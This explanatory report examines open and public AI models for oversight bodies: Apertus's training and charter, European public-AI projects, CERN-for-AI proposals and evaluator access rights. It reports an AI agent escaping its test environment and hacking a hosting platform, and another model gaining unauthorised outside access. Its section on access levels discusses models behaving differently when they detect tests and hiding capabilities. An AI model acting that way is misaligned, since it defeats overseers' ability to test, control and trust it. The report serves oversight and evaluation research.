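A language model can memorise passages from its training data and repeat them word for word, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. The Apertus team tried to prevent this by changing how it trained its models.

In ordinary training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. With enough repetitions of a passage, the model may learn to recite it. Apertus used a variant called the Goldfish loss, which ignores about one token in 50. A loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and here it is:

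L(θ) = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability that the model, with weights θ, gives to the correct token xᵢ given the earlier tokens. Gᵢ is 0 for a token that the software ignores and 1 for every other token, and |G| is the number of tokens for which Gᵢ is 1. The model still reads the ignored tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to predict them.

The gaps have to stay in the same places, because the model would soon learn every token if the software ignored different ones each time a passage appeared. The software therefore calculates each gap from the 50 tokens before it, so identical passages always have the same gaps. A 500-token extract has about ten gaps. When the model reproduces the extract, it has to guess the token at each gap, and a wrong guess can make the text that follows differ from the original.

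To test the method, the team planted extracts from out-of-copyright books in the training data, repeating some of them 128 times. It then gave the finished model the beginning of each extract and compared the model's continuation with the original. The overlap stayed around 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for extracts the model had never seen.

The method failed on famous texts. Of 10,672 planted extracts, 22 had an overlap of at least 0.7, and all 22 came from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these works with slightly different line breaks or spacing. Changing one token can move the gaps, so one copy can supply the tokens that another leaves out. Laws and well-known judgments also circulate in many versions, and a legal tool that could recite them would do no harm. But a model could also memorize a leaked witness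 statement this way if enough websites copied it.

### Whose values the model follows

After learning from web text, a model needs further training before it behaves like an assistant. The Apertus team first trained its model on about four million example questions and answers, then adjusted it towards answers that scored well, using separate methods for ordinary and controversial questions.

For ordinary questions, the scores came from an existing model that rates answers for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. For controversial ones, the team wrote the Swiss AI Charter, whose 11 articles draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. One article requires that people keep final control over decisions and that the AI show no interest in preserving itself or gaining power. The team had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rate possible answers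 against the charter from 1 to 9. Training then made Apertus more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones.

Qwen also sorted an existing set of questions into ordinary and controversial ones. The team then added questions from two other collections to the controversial group, bringing it to about 73,000 of some 450,000 questions. In a test, the best version of this sorting matched volunteers' labels 73% of the time. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only about half the questions, so some disagreement was unavoidable. Still, an auditor might want to know whether the charter was applied to questions about asylum or policing, for instance.

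The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. Among those who took a side, an average of 97% thought chatbots should usually or always follow each article. This is reassuring but not very informative, because few people would object to preventing harm or using verified facts. The survey leaves open the harder question of whether these people would recognise Apertus's answers as following the charter, because the team did not ask them to judge any.

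Because the charter and the scoring instructions are public, an overseer can object to a particular clause or try a different judge model. But the fully open model inherits judgments from Qwen, whose training data Alibaba has not published, so nobody outside the company can trace why Qwen rated one answer above another.

### Version 1.5

The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. They trained the existing models further, on another 4 trillion tokens for the smaller and 2 trillion for the larger. The new version accepts images as well as text, and has experimental support for speech. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) reports that it can handle 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 200,000 words, enough for a thick court file. Users can also turn on a mode that makes the model reason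 before answering.

Schlag told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The purpose is to give organisations a transparent foundation they can trust. This division of labour is sensible for an overseer as long as the job does not require the best model available. It also makes the project easier to defend, because Apertus can fall short of the frontier without failing at its stated purpose.

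The Swiss AI team has no filter that blocks personal data in the model's answers. According to *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the smaller model's download page, people can ask the team to delete their data. The team then tries to update its filters and release new weights at least twice a year, and it advises users to replace their copies every six months. A court would have to weigh this advice against its need for a stable tool, because it would have to test each new version. But the court could decide for itself whether to replace its copy, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw the old version.

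Publication also takes time. When the weights came out in July, the technical report with test results and training details was still some weeks away. An audit office that values full openness should wait for such documents before using a new version.

### Tracing a biased answer in a court tool

To see how the extra openness helps, suppose a court uses a tool built on Apertus to summarise tenancy disputes. A clerk notices that when the tenant comes from a certain immigrant community, the summary often mentions unpaid rent that isn't in the file.

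Open weights would be enough to show that the model was biased. An auditor could take 500 files, change only the tenants' names, and count how many summaries mention unpaid rent. They could also run the same files through Apertus without the supplier's changes. If the bias disappeared, the supplier would have introduced it. If it remained, an auditor with only the weights could not look for its source.

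With a fully open model, the auditor could then search the training data for passages that link this community with unpaid rent, and might find thousands of copies of one landlord association's web page. Such repetition is plausible because one of the datasets used for Apertus deliberately includes up to eight copies of some documents. The auditor could also search the example conversations and run the 500 files on copies of the model saved at different points in training to see when the fault first appeared.

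None of this would prove that the suspect pages caused the bias. To test that, the auditor could train small models with and without the pages, as in the flattery study, using perhaps a few thousand GPU-hours. If only the models trained on the pages showed the bias, the court would have good reason to ask the Apertus team to remove them from the next version's training data. The court could then check the published data to see whether the team had removed them.

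The tenant's lawyer could run the same search. This may be the strongest argument for full openness in a court, where the people affected by a tool need to be able to challenge it. A confidential inspection of a company's data might satisfy the court's auditor, but the tenant would still have to rely on the auditor's word.

Searching the training data is already practical. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, used standard document-search software to index 8.6 trillion tokens of Apertus's training data. A user can look for an exact phrase or allow a few words in between, so that a search for "unpaid rent" could also find "unpaid monthly rent". By the researchers' figures, the index takes up about 23 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard disks.

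The work used 7,741 hours on Alps's computing nodes, including failed attempts. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues put this at less than 0.1% of the computing used to train Apertus. But each node has four chips, so the total is about 31,000 GPU-hours by the usual count, or 0.5% of the main run. That is still little computing for a tool that many overseers could share, and the researchers have published their code.

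Bias can be worded in many ways, so searching for phrases will miss some of it. Much of Apertus's English data comes from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an index of FineWeb that can also be searched by meaning. In the tenancy example, such a search could find a page complaining that members of the community "never pay on time", even though the page contains neither "unpaid" nor "rent".

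### The limits of inspection

At 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 366,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens. Auditors therefore have to search the data, and they find only what they think to look for. The index also covers only a little over half of the training data, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that a passage is absent.

Finding offensive words in a model's training data can also be a poor guide to how the model behaves. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found words from lists of slurs and obscenities in hundreds of millions of English documents. Many of the most common were general terms such as "sex" and "sexual", which also appear in news reports and medical advice. Apertus nevertheless did well on tests for toxic output.

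Training combines the effects of billions of passages in one set of weights, rather than storing documents for the model to look up. Later training can suppress or amplify what the model learned earlier. Removing one group of documents and training the full model again would give the clearest evidence of their effect, but each attempt would take at least 6 million GPU-hours for the larger Apertus model. Experiments with small models need much less computing, but a bias may have different causes in a large model.

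Openness also achieves little unless people inspect the model. In January 2026, Tan and colleagues found that users were downloading one of Meta's small Llama models about 6 million times a month, compared with about 170,000 for a fully open OLMo model of similar size. The models that outsiders can examine most thoroughly attract much less attention. An oversight body that adopted one could not assume that volunteers had already inspected it, and would have to pay people to do so.

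Companies under scrutiny can also inspect an open model. If a securities regulator announced that it was screening filings with Apertus, a company could run its own draft through the same model and reword it until the model flagged nothing. The regulator could reduce this risk by keeping its instructions and any extra training secret. A closed model that anyone can rent creates a similar problem, so this isn't a decisive objection to openness. However, an overseer makes evasion easier if it publishes every detail of how it uses a model.

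Finally, a fully open model is not necessarily safe. Anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also chose not to make Apertus resistant to users who try to trick it into harmful answers, leaving that protection to whoever runs the model. A court would therefore need to add its own safeguards and employ staff who could maintain them.

### A public service for running the models

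Downloading a large model is free, but running it to get answers, which is called inference, requires expensive chips and people who know how to operate them. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service launched on the same day as Apertus, tries to remove this obstacle. It pools donated computing from several countries and offers free access to models from public institutions, through a chat website and a programming interface that developers can build into their own software.

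Public AI runs the official international hosting service for Apertus. It says that the hosting system it built with engineers from Amazon Web Services and Intel now also helps to serve EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA. Tan is the service's lead maintainer, so he has an interest in his paper's conclusion that governments should pay for running open models as well as training them. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a model that only a few experts can operate is of little use to a small audit office.

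For overseers, the service is most useful for trying a model before committing to it. An ombudsman's office could use it to test whether Apertus summarises complaints well enough, without buying equipment. The office should not send real complaints to an outside service without knowing where they will end up. Donated capacity can also shrink, as it did in the American NAIRR programme. But if the trial succeeds, the office can download the same weights and run them on its own machine, which a closed model does not allow.

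### Other European projects

Several European governments and the EU are funding their own models. The largest project is OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded group of 20 institutions that plans to build fully open models. Tan and colleagues report that it recently received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European supercomputers, well above what Apertus's main run used. By mid-2026 it had released only small models for researchers to compare against. Tan and colleagues call the quality so far unremarkable by the standards of leading open-weight models, although one of them receives funding from the project.

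EuroLLM, a separate project with a similar name, has delivered more. It also had EU research money and time on public supercomputers. By September 2025 it had released models with 1.7 billion and 9 billion parameters and a preview of one with 22 billion. Schlag counts it as fully open, as do Hernández-Cano and colleagues.

ALIA is the Spanish government's programme, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. In 2025 the centre released the weights of the programme's largest model, which has 40 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also class the centre's 7-billion-parameter model, Salamandra, as fully open. The Latvian company Tilde built TildeOpen with computing time it won in an EU competition. TildeOpen has 30 billion parameters, focuses on smaller European languages, and has had open weights since September 2025.

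The Dutch government put €13.5 million into GPT-NL, which began training in 2025. Its builders include the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which examines evidence for criminal cases, so an institution close to the courts has had a say in the model's design. Dutch news publishers agreed to supply articles for training. Licensing the articles treats the publishers fairly but conflicts with full openness, because a developer cannot simply put licensed articles online for everyone to search. Apertus avoided this conflict by using only text that was already openly available.

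By late 2026, overseers could already download EuroLLM, ALIA and TildeOpen, but OpenEuroLLM had not yet shown that it could produce a large model. Tan and colleagues think Europe's earlier national projects, many of them for a single language, split its public computing into shares too small for any project to build a frontier model.

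## The case for one large public laboratory

Some supporters of public AI would replace scattered grants with a single institution, because they think such grants cannot produce a strong model, however well each team spends its share. They want countries to pool their money, as European states did in 1954 when they founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. An oversight body might then have access to a publicly owned model close to the best available, and to public scientists who know how such models work.

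In *CERN for AI*, a blueprint for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues work out what one large public laboratory would take. The blueprint dates from about 2024, when European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had proposed an AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. Their example of scattered spending is ALT-EDIC, a consortium in which 16 EU countries train models in their own languages. It had less than €100 million in total, or about €6 million per country. They think nobody could build a competitive general-purpose model on that budget.

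Juijn and colleagues also have a technical reason for concentrating the money. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on parts of the same calculation and constantly exchange results. If governments spread the chips over every participating country, the exchange becomes so slow that much of the computing power is wasted. They therefore want between one and five computing sites. They also want a single hub for the researchers, because experienced researchers are scarce.

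Apertus supports only part of this argument. The Swiss team used one large machine, but one small country paid for it, and the model is good enough for many office tasks. Juijn and colleagues reply that small investments yield little because most users choose the best model and ignore the rest. The numbers in their curve relating investment to value are only illustrative. Users' preference for the best model also matters more to a company selling a chatbot than to an audit office, which can benefit from a model that hardly anyone else uses. Overseers need the much larger laboratory mainly for research on models near the frontier.

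### The €30 billion blueprint

Juijn and colleagues put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Their central estimate of €31.5 billion breaks down as follows.

| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at €65,000 each |
| Buildings, power and cooling | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
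| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A markup on the price of the chips |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

The energy assumptions actually give about €0.9 billion, but this hardly changes the total. The date of the estimate matters more, because Juijn and colleagues calculated what Europe would need to compete with the leading companies by 2026. If private computing power kept growing 2.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2025, a laboratory would need about seven times as much computing power to hold the same position two years later. Newer chips would offset some of the extra cost, but €30 billion would probably no longer be enough to compete at the frontier.

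The plan depends only partly on matching the companies. Juijn and colleagues think Europe would lose a race to build the same kind of model, so they propose three to ten research programmes on neglected methods. One might combine language models with formal logic, and another might try to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits. All would aim for "trustworthy AI", meaning systems that are safe and reliable.

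This could help overseers in a way that a copy of an American model would not. Juijn and colleagues observe that companies mostly imitate each other's strategies. A model built by a different method might fail on different cases, which would make it a better check, though someone would have to test whether it did. The plan also lets the laboratory train conventional models, which might well be ready first.

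How the laboratory is funded could pull it away from this goal. The blueprint would cost about €10.5 billion a year, roughly three-quarters of the average yearly budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's whole research programme. Juijn and colleagues suggest joint borrowing by EU countries, or a pool of money from the Commission, governments and companies. They say the laboratory would have to pay for itself if the EU borrowed. They also recognise that corporate partners might sacrifice trustworthiness for speed. They ask the laboratory's leaders to prevent this, but leaders with a loan to repay would be under pressure too.

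### Security and the risk unit

In their blueprint, Juijn and colleagues list three kinds of leader for the laboratory: respected scientists to attract researchers, an infrastructure chief who would probably come from a large technology company, and a chair who can win political support. They call for governance that is both "agile and democratic", but leave the details to a later publication. They do not settle how governments would choose the leaders, how each country would be represented or what legal form the laboratory would take. An audit office would need those answers to know whether it could use the laboratory.

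The security rules use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 against the most serious operations by leading state attackers. Most research would take place at levels 1 and 2, where the laboratory could share it with outsiders. Models that passed a danger threshold, and some work on cybersecurity and intelligence gathering, would move to levels 3 and 4. Any government that wanted access to the protected work would itself have to meet strict security standards, which a small regulator might find difficult.

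The protected part would also house a unit for risk assessment, information sharing and disclosure, called RAID. Its staff would examine frontier models, collect incident reports from companies, and pass their findings to the relevant public bodies. For example, a report of an AI-assisted cyberattack would go to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The unit would remain responsible for risks specific to AI, such as models that deceive their users.

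Juijn and colleagues want RAID to be independent of regulators so that companies have less reason to hide incidents. Similarly, pilots in the United States can report safety problems to NASA rather than to the agency that might penalise them. But a regulator would then see only what RAID passed on. The regulator would benefit from RAID's expertise, but it would still need its own legal power to demand information, as under California's duty to report critical safety incidents.

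The laboratory would not necessarily publish its best models either. Juijn and colleagues thought the models of their time were probably safe to release, but that later ones might have to stay closed. The laboratory might therefore be least open about the models that most need outside scrutiny. Outsiders could still build applications on closed models through remote access. An overseer would then depend on a public laboratory instead of a company, but would face the same limits on inspection. A court could search Apertus's training data for the source of a biased summary, but it could not do this with a closed model.

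### Different aims under one name

People use the name "CERN for AI" for projects with different aims. Juijn and colleagues combine several of these aims and mention earlier proposals costing between €25 billion and €110 billion.

One aim is economic competitiveness. In November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented von der Leyen with a plan to raise Europe's share of global AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030. According to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), Snabe also recommended European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity. A laboratory with this aim might free overseers from relying on American suppliers. But it would also have to satisfy industrial partners, and if it succeeded, regulators would have one more powerful developer to check.

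A second group mainly wants to do science on a scale that universities cannot afford. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI research laboratories, set out such a plan in February 2026. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises it as a single research centre that governments would found by treaty and run publicly. Hoos and Irgens also hope the centre would restore Europe's technological sovereignty, but they put more weight than Juijn and colleagues on following CERN's model of independence and stability. They think current EU initiatives fall short of that model, and they warn against using CERN's name for anything weaker.

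A treaty would take longer to negotiate than a three-year investment programme, but it would suit overseers better. They need the laboratory to still exist in ten years, with staff who can compare a new model with several earlier generations. The treaty would still have to give overseers access, because scientific independence alone would not stop researchers from using every available hour for their own work.

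Of the laboratory's aims, safety research would help oversight bodies most directly. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, could give them better ways to test companies' claims about their systems. Juijn and colleagues list it as a possible research programme, partly because further progress seems to need a lot of computing power. Published methods would be useful even to an audit office that never used the laboratory's machines.

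Finally, some proposals would control dangerous AI by moving its development into a few secure facilities under government supervision. Officials would see much more of what happens during training, and theft or misuse would be less likely. But evaluators would have to criticise their own government's project, and secrecy could prevent scrutiny by journalists, courts and most academics.

### How well the comparison with CERN holds

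The conditions in which CERN began resemble Europe's position in AI. After the Second World War, many European physicists left for the United States, and no European country could easily afford the accelerators that physicists needed. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint laboratory in 1949. Twelve governments signed its convention in 1953, and the convention took effect in 1954. Juijn and colleagues describe a similar loss of talent in AI. They report that 71% of researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, while more than 13% have left for the United States.

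A council of member states governs CERN, appointing the director-general and approving the budget. Each state has one vote, although richer countries pay more, so no government can direct the laboratory alone. An AI laboratory could copy this structure fairly easily.

Copying CERN's openness would be harder. In 1993 CERN put the World Wide Web software developed there into the public domain, and its large experiments release collision data, usually after a delay. CERN's convention requires the laboratory to make its scientific results generally available and to have "no concern with work for military requirements". The blueprint's protected tier would fit poorly with such a convention, because it includes work on cyber defence and intelligence gathering.

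Juijn and colleagues also say that CERN employs about 70% of the world's leading particle physicists. This is misleading, because most scientists who work with CERN are visitors paid by universities and institutes elsewhere. CERN builds and runs the accelerators, while outside teams design many of the experiments and analyse the results. The laboratory proposed in the blueprint, by contrast, would have a permanent staff of 3,000 in a central hub.

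Overseers might do better with the arrangement at the real CERN, where visiting researchers stay employed by their home institutions. A visiting evaluator who kept a job at a court or audit office would depend less on the laboratory's approval. CERN also has two separate teams, ATLAS and CMS, that study the same kinds of collision with different detectors. Both found the Higgs boson in 2012, which made the discovery much more convincing than one team's result would have been. An AI laboratory could likewise have two teams test each important model independently, but it would have to budget for the duplication from the start.

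The comparison with CERN is weakest on competition. No company offers proton collisions at the energies CERN reaches, so a physicist who needs them has few other places to go. An AI researcher can leave for a company that has more computing power and, as Juijn and colleagues note, offers shares worth millions of dollars. AI models also have commercial and military value, which results in particle physics seldom have, so governments and corporate partners have more reason to keep AI results from each other.

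Leading AI chips also fall behind newer ones within a few years, whereas CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which started up in 1959, still supplies particles to the Large Hadron Collider. In the blueprint, chips and their connections cost €18 billion, so replacing them every five years would cost €3.6 billion a year at the same prices, more than twice CERN's annual budget. Juijn and colleagues suggest that if the research failed, the laboratory could recover most of its investment in infrastructure by renting out its computers. However, the rent would fall as the chips aged.

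A treaty could give an AI laboratory secure funding and shared control, as at CERN, without making it the best in its field. That would be acceptable for oversight, because overseers would gain more from a stable laboratory that stayed a year or two behind the companies than from one that caught up briefly and then ran out of money.

### An allied project led by the United States

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies pool resources in a partnership to carry out the largest training runs at highly secure sites. Belfield argues that this could be safer, more legitimate and less likely to lead to misuse than leaving those runs to large technology companies or to one country.

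The proposal assumes that AI will keep improving mainly through more computing power. Belfield estimated that a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 and five gigawatts of electricity, over ten times the 470 megawatts in the European blueprint. Reaching that scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total, more than almost any company could afford. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better methods reduced the need for computing, or if developers could spread training over many smaller sites.

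The partnership would start with a pilot project. If that went well, the members would increase their investment, bring in the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Access to scarce advanced chips would give countries and companies a reason to join.

Belfield's plan relies on outside bodies to check the partnership. It provides for national regulation and an international agency that would monitor compliance, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. AI safety institutes would run independent tests, and regulators could eventually block the release of a dangerous model. On paper, this gives overseers a clearer role than the European blueprint does.

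Belfield's partnership might reduce the number of dangerous projects, but it would not by itself make oversight more independent. If the remaining projects joined and the partnership trained all the leading models, evaluators would have no separately developed model of similar ability to compare them with. The governments that funded the partnership would also fund most of the institutes testing its work. An inspector from outside those governments would be especially valuable, but the sites' high security could make it hard to let one in.

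### RAISE, a network instead of a laboratory

The EU's first response to the demand for a CERN for AI was the Resource for AI Science in Europe, or RAISE. The European Commission launched a pilot in November 2025 with just over €100 million from Horizon Europe. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that coordinates funding, data, computing power and researchers at existing institutions. It aims to advance AI and to help scientists use it in fields such as medicine and climate research.

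A virtual institute makes sense for scientists who already have laboratories but lack computing time or colleagues who know AI. It is also cheaper and quicker to start than a new research campus. But RAISE keeps the distributed structure that Juijn and colleagues blame for Europe's weak position, and its pilot budget is about a three-hundredth of what they asked for. RAISE could fund researchers who develop ways of testing AI, though a regulator could not rely on it for a frontier model or a permanent team of evaluators.

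### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office, describes it as an open, non-profit research laboratory. It is meant for work that goes beyond today's large language models and is too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

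EFAI will begin with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year, which could be nearly 80% of the total. They include the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. EFAI's non-profit status prevents the partners from taking dividends, but not from influencing which research the laboratory does.

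The participating countries plan to contribute 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers for five years. This equals about 11,400 AI chips running nonstop, slightly more than there are in Alps, the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus. At an assumed price of €3 per GPU-hour, the computing would be worth €300 million a year, or €1.5 billion over five years, almost twice the private commitment. If the countries do not deliver it, companies will provide most of EFAI's resources.

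The allocation is generous for research but small for competing with the leading companies. At the speed of Apertus's main training run, a year's supply of 100 million GPU-hours would provide about 1.1 × 10²⁶ calculations. That is just enough to train one model at California's threshold for a frontier model, with little left for the experiments that come before a final run. Newer chips would do more per hour, but the European blueprint assumed 400,000 advanced chips (counting two per superchip), about 35 times as many as EFAI's GPU-hours would keep running all year.

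This gap matters less if EFAI actually pursues other kinds of AI, as Juijn and colleagues recommended. Europe is also seeking far more investment for the commercial Gigafactories. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) puts that call at €30 billion, close to the price of the blueprint.

EFAI's usefulness to overseers depends largely on rules its founders have not yet settled. Its stated purposes include keeping talented researchers in Europe, making scientific breakthroughs and creating technology start-ups, none of which requires a role for regulators or courts. Its advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Advice from leading scientists may improve the research, but it does not give an audit office the right to use the laboratory.

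EFAI is to be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that EU countries use to run joint digital projects. ALT-EDIC, the language-model project that Juijn and colleagues considered too small, is also an EDIC. EFAI's consortium did not yet exist at the launch, but the Commission has promised to speed up its approval. The Commission also enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, so if EFAI released such a model, the Commission could end up supervising a laboratory it had helped to create.

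The founders could address some of these problems in the consortium's statutes. As with the Gigafactories, they could reserve a share of the computing time for overseers. A 1% share would be one million GPU-hours a year. The statutes should also keep overseers' projects confidential from EFAI's corporate partners. It would be much easier to agree on the reserved share before 2027, while nobody else has plans for those hours.

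## The case for legal access to private models instead

An overseer with a million GPU-hours at EFAI still could not examine OpenAI's newest model there, because OpenAI keeps the weights to itself. Sceptics of public AI start from this problem. They would rather use the law to open private models to inspection than have governments build models of their own. Different people defend different parts of the argument, but the whole runs as follows:

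1. The systems that most need checking are closed models, because they are the most capable and outsiders see only what the developer allows.
2. Studying a different, weaker model reveals little about them.
3. Public money and political effort should therefore go to rights of access and skilled evaluators.

The first premise holds for dangers that come from great capability, such as help with cyberattacks, but less so for everyday harms. A small open-weight model that summarises benefit claims badly can hurt thousands of people, and an auditor can already download it.

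Britain's AI Security Institute has produced good evidence for the second premise. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, which the institute used to test whether three OpenAI models could break in unaided. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in just over five hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. No security team defended the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the result probably overstates the danger to a well-defended company. But if two models from the same developer can differ this much, a test of Apertus would reveal almost nothing about what either can do.

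The premise is weaker for research into why models behave as they do. If a team finds that repeated web pages cause a bias in Apertus, they may well cause it in closed models too, since developers also train those on large amounts of web text, though someone would still have to check.

The conclusion rests partly on cost, and the sceptics have a point there. The institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, so 12 runs would cost roughly $2,000. Designing the network and paying the staff must have cost far more. Even so, 200 evaluators would cost €100 million a year at the €500,000 per person that Juijn and colleagues assumed for their European laboratory. That is less than 1% of the laboratory's yearly budget.

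### Lockwood's critique of public AI

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood (2024) attacks the idea of public frontier models more bluntly than most critics. He works in the AI infrastructure business and previously worked on government supercomputing as a contractor. His essay responds to *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman, 2024), which argued that the US government should own and run its own cloud infrastructure, develop its own models, and regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities.

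Sitaraman argues that the government needs frontier models of its own to do advanced safety research. Lockwood replies that this would mean competing directly with the largest AI companies and calls it "not tractable, full stop". Frontier models will stay proprietary unless the government prevents it, so anyone who wants to make them safer must work with the companies that own them.

Lockwood considers staffing the biggest obstacle. Engineers who can build frontier models are in high demand, and the government would have to pay some of them more than the president. Money alone would not keep them, because ambitious people also dislike slow decisions and workplaces that tolerate poor performance. Apertus is some evidence that universities can recruit enough people to build a smaller model, but it doesn't show that the government could recruit enough to build a frontier one.

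The sceptics' plan also has the staffing problem, because an evaluator who can find a flaw that OpenAI's engineers missed could probably get a job at OpenAI. But the plan needs far fewer such people than the 3,000 in the European blueprint.

Lockwood also asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. Leaving chips idle for days wastes a lot of money, and private investors would not put up with it. This is a serious risk for a regulator that relies on a federal data centre. Government evaluators would also have to stop work in a shutdown, but less equipment would sit idle.

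Another objection is that Sitaraman overlooks how much public computing already depends on companies. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy use contractors to run national facilities, and much of the software behind private AI is open source. This is an argument against a government building everything itself, but not against programmes such as NAIRR, which already get part of their supply from companies.

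Lockwood's essay, however, recommends building trust with the industry through partnership, as one might expect from someone who works in it, and does not call for legal rights of access. Its reliance on trust has since become harder to defend. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

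In September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for mandatory, independent audits. The groups complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). Someone who accepts Lockwood's doubts about public frontier models can still agree with the coalition that such audits are needed.

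### Levels of access

A right of access can mean very different things, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025) distinguish four levels in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). With "de facto white-box" access, the evaluator can run any test on the model but cannot copy its weights, while white-box access is complete.

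*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses a similar scale. Its version of white-box access explicitly includes the training data and development documents as well as the weights. It also treats access to a developer's evaluation data and computing infrastructure as separate permissions, so a law that granted "access to the model" could leave out much of what an investigator needs.

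To see what each level adds, suppose an evaluator suspects that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks only when it recognises a test.

With black-box access, the evaluator could send 100 requests that look like tests and 100 that look like ordinary office work. If the model refused 95 of the first group and only 60 of the second, the evaluator could reasonably suspect that it behaves differently when a request looks like a test. But a public service often has separate filters that block dangerous requests, so the evaluator could not be sure whether the model or a filter had refused. To settle this, the developer would have to switch the filters off.

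With grey-box access, the evaluator could look for a pattern of activations that appears when the model treats a request as a test. A technique called steering adds numbers to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. The evaluator could use it to suppress the pattern and then repeat the 100 obvious tests. A sharp fall in refusals would be much stronger evidence than the first experiment provided.

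The evaluator might also want to know whether a model that fails at hacking lacks the skill or is hiding it. De facto white-box access would let the evaluator briefly train the model on hacking tasks. If the model improved almost immediately, it had probably been able to do the tasks all along.

Training records could help explain the behaviour by showing, for instance, that the data contained many copies of published safety tests. Interviews could fill in what the records leave out. An engineer might remember that the company noticed the problem before release and decided it was too rare to matter.

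Tlaie and Farrell think outside evaluators currently get too little access. Most have only black-box access, which Tlaie and Farrell compare to "asking a machine whether it is safe". They point out that EU law already gives auditors of the largest online platforms access to source code and other relevant data. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a model's weights, unlike source code, are not written for people to read. Even developers have a limited understanding of what happens inside their models, so full access would not guarantee a clear answer.

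Deeper access also brings security risks. Someone could steal the weights, tamper with the model or use an evaluator's stolen password. Hurel and colleagues add that an evaluator's access could stay open after the work ends. Google supported their project and staff from frontier developers took part in its workshops, so the report's emphasis on security is unsurprising. The report also covers only independent researchers and private evaluators, not regulators with legal powers.

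Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's site, but they considered this unfeasible at the time of writing. They instead propose remote testing with technical protections such as secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of a computer whose contents even its operator cannot read.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has unusually strong legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model directly, through the developer's interface or other technical means, including access to source code. In September a Commission spokesman said the office could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

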